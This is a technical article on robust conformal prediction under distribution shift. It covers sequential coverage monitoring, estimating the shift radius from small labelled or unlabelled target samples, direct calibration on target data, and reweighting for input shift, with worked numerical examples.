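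Both tests assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the deployment cases. Doctors, for instance, may confirm a diagnosis only for patients who seem seriously ill, and the miss rate among those patients can differ from the overall rate.

### Monitoring after deployment

A single test can't detect shifts in the target distribution that happen after it. Repeating the test can catch later shifts, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If coverage stays at exactly 90%, a monthly test on 100 new cases has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

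In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show the same effect in a simulation. They recomputed a standard confidence bound as data came in, and its cumulative error rate quickly exceeded the nominal 10%, although the bound was accurate at any one sample size fixed in advance. Dividing the permitted error among the repeated tests keeps the cumulative rate within 10%, but they found that it greatly reduces power.

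Their alternative uses a confidence bound that is valid at all times at once. For a loss such as a miss, the procedure is:

1. On a labelled sample from the original distribution, compute an upper bound on the original miss rate.
2. After each new label from deployment, compute a lower bound on the average miss rate so far. With high probability, this bound is correct at every step simultaneously.
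3. Raise an alarm as soon as the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen beforehand.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This holds even if the deployment distribution keeps drifting, provided the cases are independent and the user picks a suitable bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that one can also compare the lower bound with a fixed limit. This suits robust sets, which are designed to have a miss rate of at most α whatever the original rate was, so the first step is unnecessary.

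The procedure ignores shifts that don't harm coverage. With a robust set, it therefore doesn't react to a divergence above ρ as long as coverage holds, as in the invented example with a divergence of 1 and a coverage of 96.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on prediction sets for CIFAR-10 images with three strengths of artificial fog, using a target miss rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points. Only the densest fog consistently harmed coverage. When they lowered the target miss rate to 5%, the sets were larger and the fog harmed coverage less.

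Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a closely related test that is simple enough to run by hand. It takes the form of a bet against the claim that the miss rate is at most α. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each labelled case multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − α)

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ ≥ 0 sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20.

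With λ = 5/9, the best choice when the true miss rate is 15%, each miss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each covered case multiplies it by 0.944. The alarm then takes roughly 260 labelled cases on average at 85% coverage, and fewer than 50 at 73%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar result for a related method, whose expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows. At 88% coverage, the wealth tends to shrink with this λ and the alarm may never be raised, while a smaller λ would need about 1,400 cases. The bettor can adjust λ between cases, as long as each bet depends only on earlier ones.

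A long period without shift delays the alarm. If the set from the example is first used on 500 cases without shift, the wealth shrinks to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If coverage then drops to 85%, the same bet needs about 1,600 more cases to bring the wealth to 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a procedure that avoids this by starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any test rejects. The guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will eventually occur and the theory only ensures that the average time to the first one is at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 0.05, that average could be as low as 20 cases. With δ = 0.001, it is at least 1,000, and the average delay at 85% coverage is at most about 600 cases.

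Using many starting points also helps detect shifts that come and go. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that if coverage swings above and below its target, the errors counted from a single starting point can cancel and leave the drift unnoticed.

All of these monitors need true labels, though the labels may arrive late. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists variants that work with few labels or that replace labels with a second model trained to predict errors. It also warns about systems that keep adapting after deployment. Adaptation can make successive scores depend on one another, which makes a monitor that assumes exchangeable scores unreliable. An error-predicting model may also fail under the shift it is meant to detect.

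### After an alarm

If ρ* were at most ρ, coverage would be at least 1 − α, so an alarm is evidence that the radius was too small. The alarm could also be one of the permitted false alarms or the result of an unlucky calibration sample, which with 1,000 scores can lower coverage by one or two percentage points. If there has been no alarm, the radius could still be too small, with too few misses so far to show it.

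The first decision is how to handle new cases in the meantime, for example by referring them to a person. Timans and colleagues mention stopping a production line as a possible response, which shows why limiting false alarms matters.

The misses give only a lower bound on how far to raise the radius. If coverage has fallen to 85% for the set built with ρ = 0.05, the chi-squared divergence must be at least about 0.20. A new set built for 0.20 could still miss every case the old set missed, because all of their scores could lie above its cut at the 0.973 level.

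Timans and colleagues suggest running a separate bet for each of several candidate thresholds from the start. After an alarm for the current threshold, the user can look for a higher one that the data have not yet ruled out. The false alarm guarantee holds over time for each threshold, but it holds for one picked afterwards from those remaining only if the user corrects for the number of candidates. Timans and colleagues leave how to update the model to future work.

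Another option is to give up the fixed threshold. Adaptive conformal inference changes the working miss level after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied this rule to hourly scores of AI agents. After one agent was updated to a new version, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours and settled again over 48 hours. In stable periods they were 8% wider than ordinary intervals. The rule needs no radius, but it needs a steady supply of outcomes. It controls only the long-run share of misses and gives no assurance for cases just after a shift, which a radius is supposed to protect.

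Retraining the model recovered 19 percentage points of coverage in the COVID-19 case study, but this result came from a single random seed and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After retraining, the user also needs to recalibrate and, if the old radius was defined in terms of the scores, needs a new radius.

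## Estimating the radius from a small labelled target sample

Labels from the target distribution can reveal a loss of coverage and help set the radius. Users typically have many calibration cases and few target cases. A robotics team, for instance, can run a simulator thousands of times to calibrate a safety monitor but may have only 50 recorded runs of the real robot. The team can estimate how far apart the scores from the two sources are and use the result as ρ.

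A radius estimated from a small labelled target sample is useful as a rough guide. But a coverage guarantee requires the radius to be at least as large as the true divergence, and a small sample can't establish an upper bound on the KL or chi-squared divergence without further assumptions. If the sample is large enough to support a guarantee, calibrating on it directly is usually simpler.

### The procedure

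Suppose there are n calibration scores and m labelled target cases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the scores of the target cases with the same model and score function as in calibration.
2. Estimate the divergence of the target scores from the calibration scores.
3. Add a margin for sampling error.
4. Use the result as ρ and cut the calibration scores at the inflated level.

There are three common ways to carry out the second step. The first, a density plug-in, estimates a smooth density for each set of scores and puts both into the divergence formula. The usual choice is a kernel density estimate, which replaces every score with a narrow bell curve centred on it and averages the curves. The user must choose the curves' width, called the bandwidth.

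A histogram estimate divides the scores into bins and compares the share of calibration scores in each bin, p_j, with the share of target scores, q_j. The total variation estimate is ½ Σ|q_j − p_j|, and the chi-squared estimate is Σ(q_j − p_j)²/p_j.

The third method trains a classifier to tell target scores from calibration scores. If the classifier gives a score s the probability c(s) of coming from the target, the estimated ratio dQ/dP at s is

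[c(s)/(1 − c(s))] × (n/m)

Averaging f of this ratio over the calibration scores estimates the divergence. The classifier can also take the full inputs and labels, but the result then estimates the data-level divergence, which can be much larger than the score-level one.

For example, suppose that we divide 1,000 calibration scores into five bins of 200, and that 50 target scores fall into these bins as follows.

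| Bin | Calibration share | Target cases | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.20 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.20 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.20 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Highest scores | 0.20 | 14 | 0.28 |

The estimated radius is 0.08 for total variation and 0.044 for chi-squared. At α = 0.1 and without a margin, the cut falls at the 981st calibration score for total variation and the 948th for chi-squared. Both results are mostly noise, even though they look reasonable.

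### Noise and smoothing

A divergence is never negative, so random differences between two samples push the estimate up. If the target and calibration distributions are identical, a chi-squared estimate from k bins averages about (k − 1)/m when n is large. With five bins and 50 target cases, that is 0.08, almost twice the estimate in the example. The example therefore contains no evidence of a shift, although having 14 cases in the top bin instead of 10 might look like one.

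Using more bins increases the upward bias of the estimate. With 20 bins of equal size, 50 target cases and no shift, the chi-squared estimate averages about 0.38, which would raise the level from 0.90 to 0.982. The total variation estimate averages about 0.25, and at α = 0.1 the prediction set would then have to contain every label. Subtracting the expected noise of 0.38 from the chi-squared estimate corrects the average but leaves a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

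Fewer bins reduce the noise but can hide a real shift. Binning is a function of the scores, so by the data-processing inequality, the true divergence between the binned scores can't exceed the divergence between the original scores. If scores within the top bin are higher in the target, the histogram doesn't change, even though coverage may fall.

Kernel estimates have the same two problems. Smoothing with a kernel amounts to adding a little random noise to every score, and doing this to both distributions can reduce the distance between them but never increase it. Sampling error tends to raise the estimate. For two samples of 800 from the same normal distribution, where the true distance is zero, a Gaussian kernel with a common default bandwidth of n^(−1/5) standard deviations gives an average total variation distance of about 0.04. The two errors can partly cancel, but the user can't tell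 from the estimate which one is larger.

Similarly, a classifier that overfits finds differences that don't exist, and one that is too simple misses real ones. Testing it on held-out cases removes the first problem but not the second. With equal numbers from both sources, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of 56% on a very large held-out sample would therefore show that the distance is at least 0.12.

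### Examples from the verification of autonomous systems

Some of the clearest uses of this procedure are in research on autonomous systems, because developers often calibrate in a simulator and deploy in the real world. In runtime verification, a monitor observes the first part of a run and predicts whether the rest will meet a safety requirement. Robust conformal prediction then adds a margin for error in that prediction.

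Zhao and colleagues estimated the radius using Gaussian kernel density estimates. For the robot arm, they drew 800 trajectories from each distribution, computed the scores and integrated half the absolute difference between the two estimated densities. They repeated this for three different scores and took the largest result so that they could use one radius for all their methods. They added no margin to it. For a simpler example with the simulated height of an F-16 aircraft, they used 1,000 trajectories from each distribution.

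*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same estimator to simulated drones flying between obstacles. Their reference speed was 6 in the calibration distribution and 5.9 in the target distribution. The comparison used 800 calibration trajectories and 500 target trajectories, again without a margin.

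Lindemann and colleagues give another F-16 example, in which the shift affects the aircraft's starting altitude and speed. They estimated the total variation distance at about 0.129 and set the radius to exactly that value. They don't state how many samples they used for the estimate.

All these experiments aimed for 80% coverage. The following table gives each radius and the inflated level it implies before the finite-sample correction.

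| System | Source | Trajectories compared | Radius | Inflated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, noisy height | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.142 | 0.942 |
| Robot arm, all time steps | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | 800 and 800 | 0.051 | 0.851 |
| Robot arm, 25 time steps | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | 800 and 800 | 0.076 | 0.876 |
| F-16, shifted start | Lindemann and colleagues | Not stated | 0.129 | 0.929 |
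| One drone in a swarm of 5 | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 800 and 500 | 0.172 | 0.972 |
| Swarm of 5 | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 800 and 500 | 0.140 | 0.940 |
| Swarm of 7 | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 800 and 500 | 0.077 | 0.877 |
| Swarm of 10 | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 800 and 500 | 0.145 | 0.945 |

The robust sets generally reached their target. In the noisy F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times, each with 2,000 calibration and 100 test trajectories. Their direct method, which bounds the safety measure itself, reached the desired 80% only in its robust version. Their indirect methods are more cautious because they first bound the individual states or conditions and then assume the worst case. These methods reached 80% even without a radius.

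Lindemann and colleagues found the same pattern over 500 repetitions with 700 calibration and 200 test trajectories. In the drone experiments, the direct method's coverage was centred above 80% with the radius, but fell short of that level without it for the swarm of 5. The three papers show coverage as histograms, so they give no exact averages to compare with the inflated levels.

These results don't show that the estimated radii were accurate. The robot arm's radius of 0.051 is only slightly above the 0.04 that sampling noise alone would produce for normally distributed scores, and taking the largest of three estimates adds to the upward bias. A true distance of 0.01 or 0.02 could well have led to the same radius. The estimate for the swarm of 7 is about half the estimates for the swarms of 5 and 10, but without error bars we can't tell whether the shift was really smaller.

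The drone study drew its test trajectories from the same 500 it had used to estimate the radius, so a new set of flights from the target distribution would have been a stricter test.

In two cases, the experiment's design gives a better upper limit than the estimate. In the shifted F-16 example, only the starting conditions change. Their means move by 0.2 standard deviations in each of two independent coordinates, so the total variation distance can be calculated exactly and is about 0.112. By the data-processing inequality, the distance between the two distributions of any score cannot be larger. The radius of 0.129 is therefore valid, but 0.112 would also have been valid and has no sampling error. For the robot arm, the shift in the starting positions similarly limits the distance to about 0.098.

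This shortcut doesn't work for the drones because each distribution has one fixed reference speed, and the total variation distance between two different fixed numbers is 1. One has to compare the resulting flights instead.

None of these studies tested a shift from simulation to reality, since the target trajectories were also simulated. In both the robot paper and the drone paper, Zhao and colleagues say that they estimate the radius to validate their algorithms, and that in practice it can serve as a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control. They also did not need a radius, because they could have set the threshold from their 500 labelled target trajectories alone. A threshold set this way for 80% coverage would typically have had actual coverage within about two percentage points of 80%.

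The same procedure applies when the calibration data come from a generative model instead of a physical simulator, as in *When Environments Shift*. The procedure then compares the generated scores with real scores observed under the same condition.

### Lower bounds on the divergence

The estimates above may be too high or too low, but a sample can give a lower bound on the divergence. The simplest evidence is a fall in coverage, as in the kidney disease example. Coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.88 on the new CIFAR-10 images, so the chi-squared divergence must be at least 0.07²/(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.10. The corresponding lower bounds are 0.07 for total variation and about 0.038 for KL.

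The calculation treats both coverages as exact. With only 50 target cases, 88% coverage means 6 misses, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true coverage is about 94.6%. The lower bound on chi-squared then drops below 0.001. With 200 cases and 24 misses it is about 0.02, and with 1,000 cases and 120 misses it is about 0.06, still well below the 0.10 obtained by treating the coverages as exact.

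Quantities other than coverage also give lower bounds on the divergence. For any function h of the score, the chi-squared divergence is at least the squared difference between the target and calibration averages of h, divided by the variance of h under the calibration distribution. If the average score rises by half a calibration standard deviation, the divergence is at least 0.25. The user should choose h before looking at the target sample, or correct for the number of functions tried, because the most extreme of many comparisons will look like a shift even when there is none.

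These bounds can show that a proposed radius is smaller than the true divergence, but not that it is large enough, because the divergence may be far greater than any difference visible in the sample.

### Why an upper bound is impossible for KL and chi-squared

Suppose a small region of scores has probability 0.01 under the target distribution and one in a million under the calibration distribution. Outside it, the two distributions have the same shape. The region alone adds

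(0.01 − 0.000001)²/0.000001 ≈ 100

to the chi-squared divergence. A sample of 50 target cases contains no case from the region with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A sample of 1,000 calibration cases almost certainly contains none either. In most attempts, then, the data look exactly as they would without any shift, and any reasonable estimator returns a small number instead of 100.

The region's contribution has no upper bound as its calibration probability approaches zero. If that probability is one in a billion, the contribution is about 100,000. KL is also unbounded, but it grows more slowly because the ratio enters through a logarithm.

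This example generalizes to a proof that covers any rule for computing a finite upper limit on the divergence from the two samples. Suppose there is no shift at first, and then a share of 0.001 of the target distribution moves into a region that the calibration distribution almost never reaches. A sample of 50 target cases misses this region about 95% of the time, and the rule then returns the same limits as it did without the shift. If the region is rare enough under the calibration distribution, the true divergence exceeds nearly all of these limits. No rule can therefore give finite limits that are correct 95% of the time for every pair of distributions. A larger target sample doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument works with a smaller share.

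The hidden region has little effect on coverage, however. It contains 1% of the target, so even if the prediction set misses every case in it, coverage falls by at most about one percentage point. A chi-squared radius of 100 would be far larger than needed to protect against this loss.

A sample generally can't establish an upper bound on total variation below its maximum of 1. For example, the target scores might come from a fixed list of a million values, each originally drawn from a continuous calibration distribution. The calibration distribution gives this list probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1. Yet 50 draws from the list look just like 50 new draws from the calibration distribution, and any threshold has almost the same coverage under both distributions.

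Kernel estimates exclude such cases by treating the densities as smooth. The bootstrap, a common way of adding a margin, draws new samples from the observed scores with replacement, repeats the estimate on each and takes a high percentile of the results. This gives some idea of the sampling error, but if the original sample missed a region, every bootstrap sample will miss it too.

Fixed bins make an upper bound possible for total variation. The user has to choose the bins in advance and round every score up to the top of its bin, so that the prediction set depends only on the binned scores. With probability at least 1 − η, the distance between the binned distributions is then at most the histogram estimate plus

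√(ln(1/η)(1/m + 1/n)/2)

With 50 target cases, 1,000 calibration cases and η = 0.05, this margin is about 0.18, so at α = 0.1 the prediction set contains every label.

### Bounding the gap between the cumulative distributions

A weaker comparison than the full divergence is enough for coverage. Let F_P(s) and F_Q(s) be the shares of the calibration and target distributions, respectively, with scores of at most s. These are the coverages of a cutoff at s. Let Δ be the largest value of F_P(s) − F_Q(s) over all s, which is the most that coverage can fall from calibration to target at any single cutoff.

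If Δ is known, setting the threshold at the 1 − α + Δ quantile of the calibration distribution guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on the target. Δ can thus be used in the same way as a total variation radius, and it is never larger than the total variation distance. In the example with a list of a million values, Δ is close to zero although the distance is 1.

Unlike the divergences, Δ has an upper bound that holds for all distributions. It follows from the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Lindemann and colleagues use to compare different kinds of coverage guarantee. If F̂_Q(s) is the share of the m target scores at or below s, then with probability at least 1 − η,

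F_Q(s) ≥ F̂_Q(s) − √(ln(1/η)/(2m)) for every s at once

So Δ is at most the largest observed value of F_P(s) − F̂_Q(s) plus a margin equal to the square root. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.17 for 50 target cases and 0.087 for 200. Even if the two samples agree perfectly, the margin has to be below α for the prediction set to exclude anything, which takes about 150 target cases at α = 0.1.

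That number also assumes that the calibration distribution is known exactly. With 1,000 calibration scores, F_P needs a similar margin. Splitting the permitted error equally between the calibration and target estimates raises the requirement to about 570 target cases.

The user can avoid the second margin by choosing the cut from the target sample alone. The inequality already gives a lower limit on F_Q(s), the coverage of a cut at s on the target distribution, so the user can pick the lowest s for which F̂_Q(s) minus the margin is at least 1 − α. Estimating Δ first can never give a lower cut. If F_P(s) = 1 − α + Δ̂ + margin, where Δ̂ is the largest observed gap, then F̂_Q(s) is at least 1 − α + margin, so s already passes the direct test.

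### Calibrating directly on the target sample

Once the target scores alone set the cut, other methods work better than this inequality, which holds for every possible cut when only one is needed. One such method is ordinary split conformal prediction, with the target sample used as the calibration sample. Lindemann and colleagues state that it needs at least (1 − α)/α cases to give a finite threshold. For 90% coverage, this means 9 cases, compared with the 150 above, and the cut is the largest of the nine scores.

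The guarantee for nine cases is an average over possible samples, and coverage varies a lot from one sample to another. Lindemann and colleagues show that, for continuous scores, coverage follows an exact beta distribution. With nine cases, true coverage is below 90% in about 39% of samples and below 80% in about 13%. With 50 cases, it is below about 83% in only 5% of samples.

A user who wants 95% confidence in the coverage of one particular cut needs a higher cut. If the cut is the largest of m scores, the probability that its coverage is below 90% is 0.9^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 29. With larger samples, the binomial distribution determines how many scores may lie above the cut. The table gives the cut's rank among the m target scores for 90% coverage.

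| Target cases m | Average coverage | 95% confidence, exact | 95% confidence, uniform inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | None | None |
| 29 | 27th | 29th | None |
| 50 | 46th | 49th | None |
| 100 | 91st | 96th | None |
| 150 | 136th | 142nd | 150th |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 198th |

The methods in the last two columns both guarantee at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. With 200 cases, the exact method leaves 12 scores above the cut and the uniform inequality only 2. Neither method needs a radius, the original calibration sample or any assumption about the shift, but both need independent labelled cases from the distribution on which the sets will be used.

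Direct calibration should be the default for a user who has 30 or more suitable cases and wants 90% coverage, because I see little reason in this comparison to estimate a divergence first.

### When a radius is still useful

Direct calibration guarantees coverage only for the distribution that produced the target sample. If a hospital labels 200 cases in January and uses the resulting threshold until December, the distribution may shift again during that time. To allow for this, the hospital can treat the January sample as the new calibration sample and put a radius around it. This radius has to cover only changes since January, not the whole difference from the original training hospital.

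The extra protection requires more cases because the inflated level can be at most m/(m + 1). At α = 0.1, a chi-squared radius of 0.05 needs 19 cases instead of 9, and a 95%-confidence version that uses the largest score needs 58 instead of 29. Choosing the radius for the rest of the year still requires an assumption or evidence from earlier changes, since the January cases can't determine it.

A radius can also help when there are many calibration cases but too few target cases to calibrate on directly, especially at high coverage. For 99% coverage, direct calibration needs 99 target cases for the average guarantee and 299 for the 95%-confidence version. A team with 50 real runs and 10,000 simulated ones can't get either guarantee this way. With a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the simulated scores give an inflated level of 0.9985, and the cutoff is the 9,987th smallest score. The team takes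 the shape of the upper tail from the simulated scores and uses the real runs to help judge the size of the shift.

A sample of 50 cases contains, on average, only 0.5 cases above the target's 99% quantile, so the team has to assume that the part of the distribution it observes is a fair guide to changes in the tail. A total variation radius of 0.05 would not help either, because it exceeds the permitted miss rate of 0.01.

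A threshold computed directly from a few target cases is also unstable. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the ideal half-width for 90% coverage is 1.64. With nine target cases, the threshold is the largest absolute error, which lies between about 1.21 and 2.52 in 80% of samples. A threshold from 1,000 simulated scores varies much less, but it can be consistently wrong if the radius is wrong. The choice between them depends on how much the team trusts its assumption about the shift.

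### Coverage with an estimated radius

An estimated radius ρ̂ adds another way for the guarantee to fail. Suppose the estimation method returns a value of at least ρ* with probability 1 − η, and the data used for the estimate are independent of both the calibration scores and the new case. Then the overall coverage is at least

(1 − α)(1 − η)

The bound follows by conditioning on the estimation data. When ρ̂ ≥ ρ*, independence leaves the distributions of the calibration scores and the new case unchanged, so the usual guarantee gives coverage of at least 1 − α. The estimate satisfies ρ̂ ≥ ρ* with probability at least 1 − η, and coverage is at least zero otherwise, so overall coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − η).

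With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 85.5%. Restoring 90% requires building the set for coverage of 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%. At a chi-squared radius of 0.05, this raises the level from 0.949 to 0.979 and moves the cutoff among 1,000 scores from the 951st to the 981st. A smaller η makes this increase smaller but generally requires a larger margin on the radius.

The kernel and histogram estimates use the calibration scores, so ρ̂ is no longer independent of those scores. The user can either split the calibration sample, using one part to estimate the radius and the other to set the threshold, or reuse the scores and accept a slightly weaker guarantee. Whenever ρ̂ ≥ ρ*, the prediction set contains the set built with ρ*. It can therefore miss the true outcome only if the set for ρ* misses it, which has probability at most α, or if ρ̂ < ρ*, which has probability at most η. Coverage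 is at least 1 − α − η regardless of how the data overlap. In the example this bound is 85%, only half a percentage point lower than the guarantee under independence.

Both results depend on knowing η, which an estimate without a margin doesn't provide. If the estimate's errors are symmetric around ρ*, it is too small half the time, and the product guarantees only 45% coverage for a 90% target. Actual coverage would normally be much higher, because a radius that is slightly too small reduces coverage only slightly.

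For total variation, each 0.01 by which the radius falls short of ρ* lowers coverage by at most one percentage point. With independent estimation data, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α minus the average shortfall, counting estimates above ρ* as zero shortfall. If α = 0.1 and the estimation error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03, the average shortfall is about 0.012 and coverage is at least 88.8%. This may explain why radii without a margin can work well in experiments. Using this bound still requires knowing the estimator's error, which for continuous scores depends on smoothness or some other assumption about the two distributions.

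These figures are also averages over possible estimation samples. A team usually estimates the radius once and then uses it for thousands of cases. If its 50 target runs happen to be unusually easy, the radius will be too small for all of those cases.

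## What unlabelled target data can say about the radius

Target cases often arrive without labels. A hospital, for example, has new patients' records on the day of admission but may wait months for confirmed diagnoses. The hospital can use the records alone to estimate how the distribution of records has shifted, but not whether the relationship between records and diagnoses has changed.

### Input shift and conditional shift

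A change of distribution has two components. The input shift, usually called covariate shift, is a change in how often each kind of input occurs. The conditional shift is a change in the labels that go with a given input. With enough unlabelled target inputs, one can estimate the input shift but can't conclude anything certain about the conditional shift.

Suppose that in the calibration distribution y = x + noise, where the noise is standard normal, and that the model correctly predicts x. Two targets have exactly the same inputs as the calibration distribution:

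- Target A: y = x + noise
- Target B: y = x + 3 + noise

The ordinary 90% interval covers 90% of target A and about 9% of target B. The unlabelled data from the two targets look the same, so any rule that computes a radius from the inputs gives both targets the same radius.

For KL, the two components add up to the data-level divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[ KL(Q_(Y|X)‖P_(Y|X)) ]

The first term compares the inputs, and the second averages the conditional divergence over the target inputs. The input term is therefore a lower bound on the data-level divergence, but not on the score-level divergence, which was zero in the earlier example with ten features despite a large input shift. So the inputs can't show whether a score-level radius is large enough.

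### Reweighting the inputs and keeping a radius for the rest

Ai and Ren correct for the input shift directly and use the radius only for the conditional shift. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell target inputs from calibration inputs, and convert its probabilities into an estimate ŵ(x) of the input ratio w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X.
2. Weight each calibration score by the estimated ratio at its input. The new case also gets a weight, attached to an infinite score.
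3. Cut the weighted scores at the inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α) for the conditional radius ρ.

The weighted scores represent a population with the target's inputs and the calibration distribution's labelling rule. The inflated level then allows for a change in that rule.

In the earlier example with two sensors, the noisy sensor's share of the readings rose from 10% to 30%. If the data record which sensor produced each reading, the weights are 3 for the noisy sensor and 0.78 for the quiet one. The weighted 90% cutoff is then 2.21, exactly the value that gives 90% coverage on the target, instead of the 2.99 from the full-data chi-squared radius, and the conditional radius can be zero. If the data don't record the sensor, this change is part of the conditional shift and reweighting can't correct for it.

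Ai and Ren require the conditional divergence to be at most ρ at almost every input. Bounding its average over the target inputs by ρ would give the same coverage, because that average is the divergence between the target and the reweighted calibration distribution. For KL, the average equals the data-level divergence minus the input term, so the required radius is smaller than a data-level one. But no amount of unlabelled data can check this radius, as targets A and B show.

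Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, from n scores to roughly n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target input distribution from the calibration one. In the ten-feature example this divergence was about 22,000, so 1,000 scores would give an effective sample size below one, even though the ordinary method needed no correction there. If some target inputs never occur in the calibration distribution, the ratio needed for reweighting doesn't exist.

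### The cost of an error in the estimated ratio

When ρ is at least the true conditional divergence, and for KL or chi-squared, Ai and Ren prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ g′(g⁻¹(1 − α)) × E_P| ŵ(X)/E_P[ŵ(X)] − w(X) |

Here g′ is the slope of g. Half the expectation is the total variation distance between the reweighted calibration inputs and the true target inputs. If the weights are exact, this distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

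The slope is 1 when ρ = 0 and grows with the radius. At α = 0.1 and a chi-squared radius of 0.05, it is about 1.46, so a total variation error of 0.05 in the inputs lowers the guarantee from 90% to 82.7%. With a radius of zero, the same error lowers it to 85%. As with scores, a sample can't give an upper bound on this error without further assumptions. But if a second classifier can still separate the reweighted inputs from held-out target inputs, the weights are poor.

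For high-dimensional inputs, where the ratio is hard to estimate, Ai and Ren propose a second version that also estimates the distribution of the score given the input. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors and on terms that shrink as the samples grow. A good estimate of either quantity can therefore make up for a mediocre estimate of the other.

### How Ai and Ren set the radius

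Ai and Ren set the conditional shift in their simulations themselves, so they knew its size. The inputs had 50 features. Residuals of at least 1.86 in absolute value were 1.59 times as common in the target as in calibration, and smaller ones were 0.96 times as common, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.01. They aimed for 90% coverage and tried radii from 0.005 to 0.025 in steps of 0.005, with 100 runs for each.

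Both weighted methods had almost exactly 90% coverage at ρ = 0.01. This is expected from the design, because the altered residuals make up 6.3% of the calibration distribution and 10% of the target. That is the worst shift for 90% coverage at this divergence, so the required radius equals the true one. With weights but no radius, coverage was below 90%; for a perfect model, it would be 86.4%.

Ai and Ren compared this with the method of Cauchois and colleagues, setting that method's radius to ρ plus the estimated KL divergence of the inputs. In the setting with the largest input shift, two features each moved by 0.8 standard deviations, which adds 0.64 to the radius. With 1,000 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the intervals are finite only if the KL radius is below about 0.37, so here they must be infinite. Ai and Ren often found infinite intervals for this method.

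In three applications to real data, they aimed for 80% coverage and again tried a range of KL radii in steps of 0.005.

| Prediction task | Calibration population | Target population | Radii tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' outcomes with a "growth mindset" intervention | 3,384 students who received it | 7,007 who did not | 0.001, and 0.005 to 0.04 |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | New York, 103,021 people | South Dakota, 4,899 people | 0.005 to 0.04 |
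| Willingness to share COVID-19 headlines | Original study, 811 people | Replication, 1,583 people | 0.005 to 0.04 |

These counts are from before the data were split, and each run of the income task drew 2,000 people from each state. For the students, Ai and Ren simulated the outcomes and removed two features to imitate hidden confounding.

At 80% coverage, a radius of 0.005 raises the level to 0.838, which protects against a 23% increase in missed cases. A radius of 0.04 raises it to 0.896, which protects against a near doubling. In all three tasks, ordinary sets and weighted sets without a radius covered less than 80%. Weighted sets with a radius had roughly the right coverage over a wide range of ρ, and the method with a single joint radius was too conservative.

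None of these radii came from the unlabelled data. Ai and Ren could see which values worked because they had the target outcomes, real or simulated. A user without labels could see how the sets grow with ρ, but could not measure their coverage. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper bound on ρ from a few labelled target cases, or computing the sets for several radii and weighing robustness against set size.

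### Using the input shift to predict the conditional shift

Populations that differ more in their inputs may also tend to differ more in their labelling rules. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested this idea in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 studies from 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. The studies came from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they used all the data from the first and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and political ideology, from the second. They then tried to predict the experimental result at the second site.

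The 95% prediction intervals that adjusted only for the characteristics contained the second site's estimate too rarely, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift. So there was a conditional shift, even though the laboratories had tried to follow the same protocol.

To compare the two shifts, they put both in units of standard deviations. Let φ be a quantity computed for each participant whose average is the experimental effect, and let φ_P(x) be its average at the first site among participants with characteristics x. With L characteristics, the measures are:

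- conditional shift: |E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))
- input shift: t = √( (1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) )

On this scale, the conditional shift was at most as large as the input shift for most pairs of sites. Intervals built by assuming this bound reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on a worst-case KL radius also reached 95% coverage, but they were much wider. Jin and colleagues set that radius using data that would be unavailable in practice.

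They explain the pattern with a model of random shift. It divides the population into many small groups, by recorded and unrecorded characteristics, and multiplies each group's weight by an independent random factor. The average of any characteristic then moves by an amount proportional to its standard deviation. The standardized conditional shift tends to be smaller because part of the variation in φ comes from the random assignment of participants to treatment, which doesn't change between sites.

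### From the input shift to a radius

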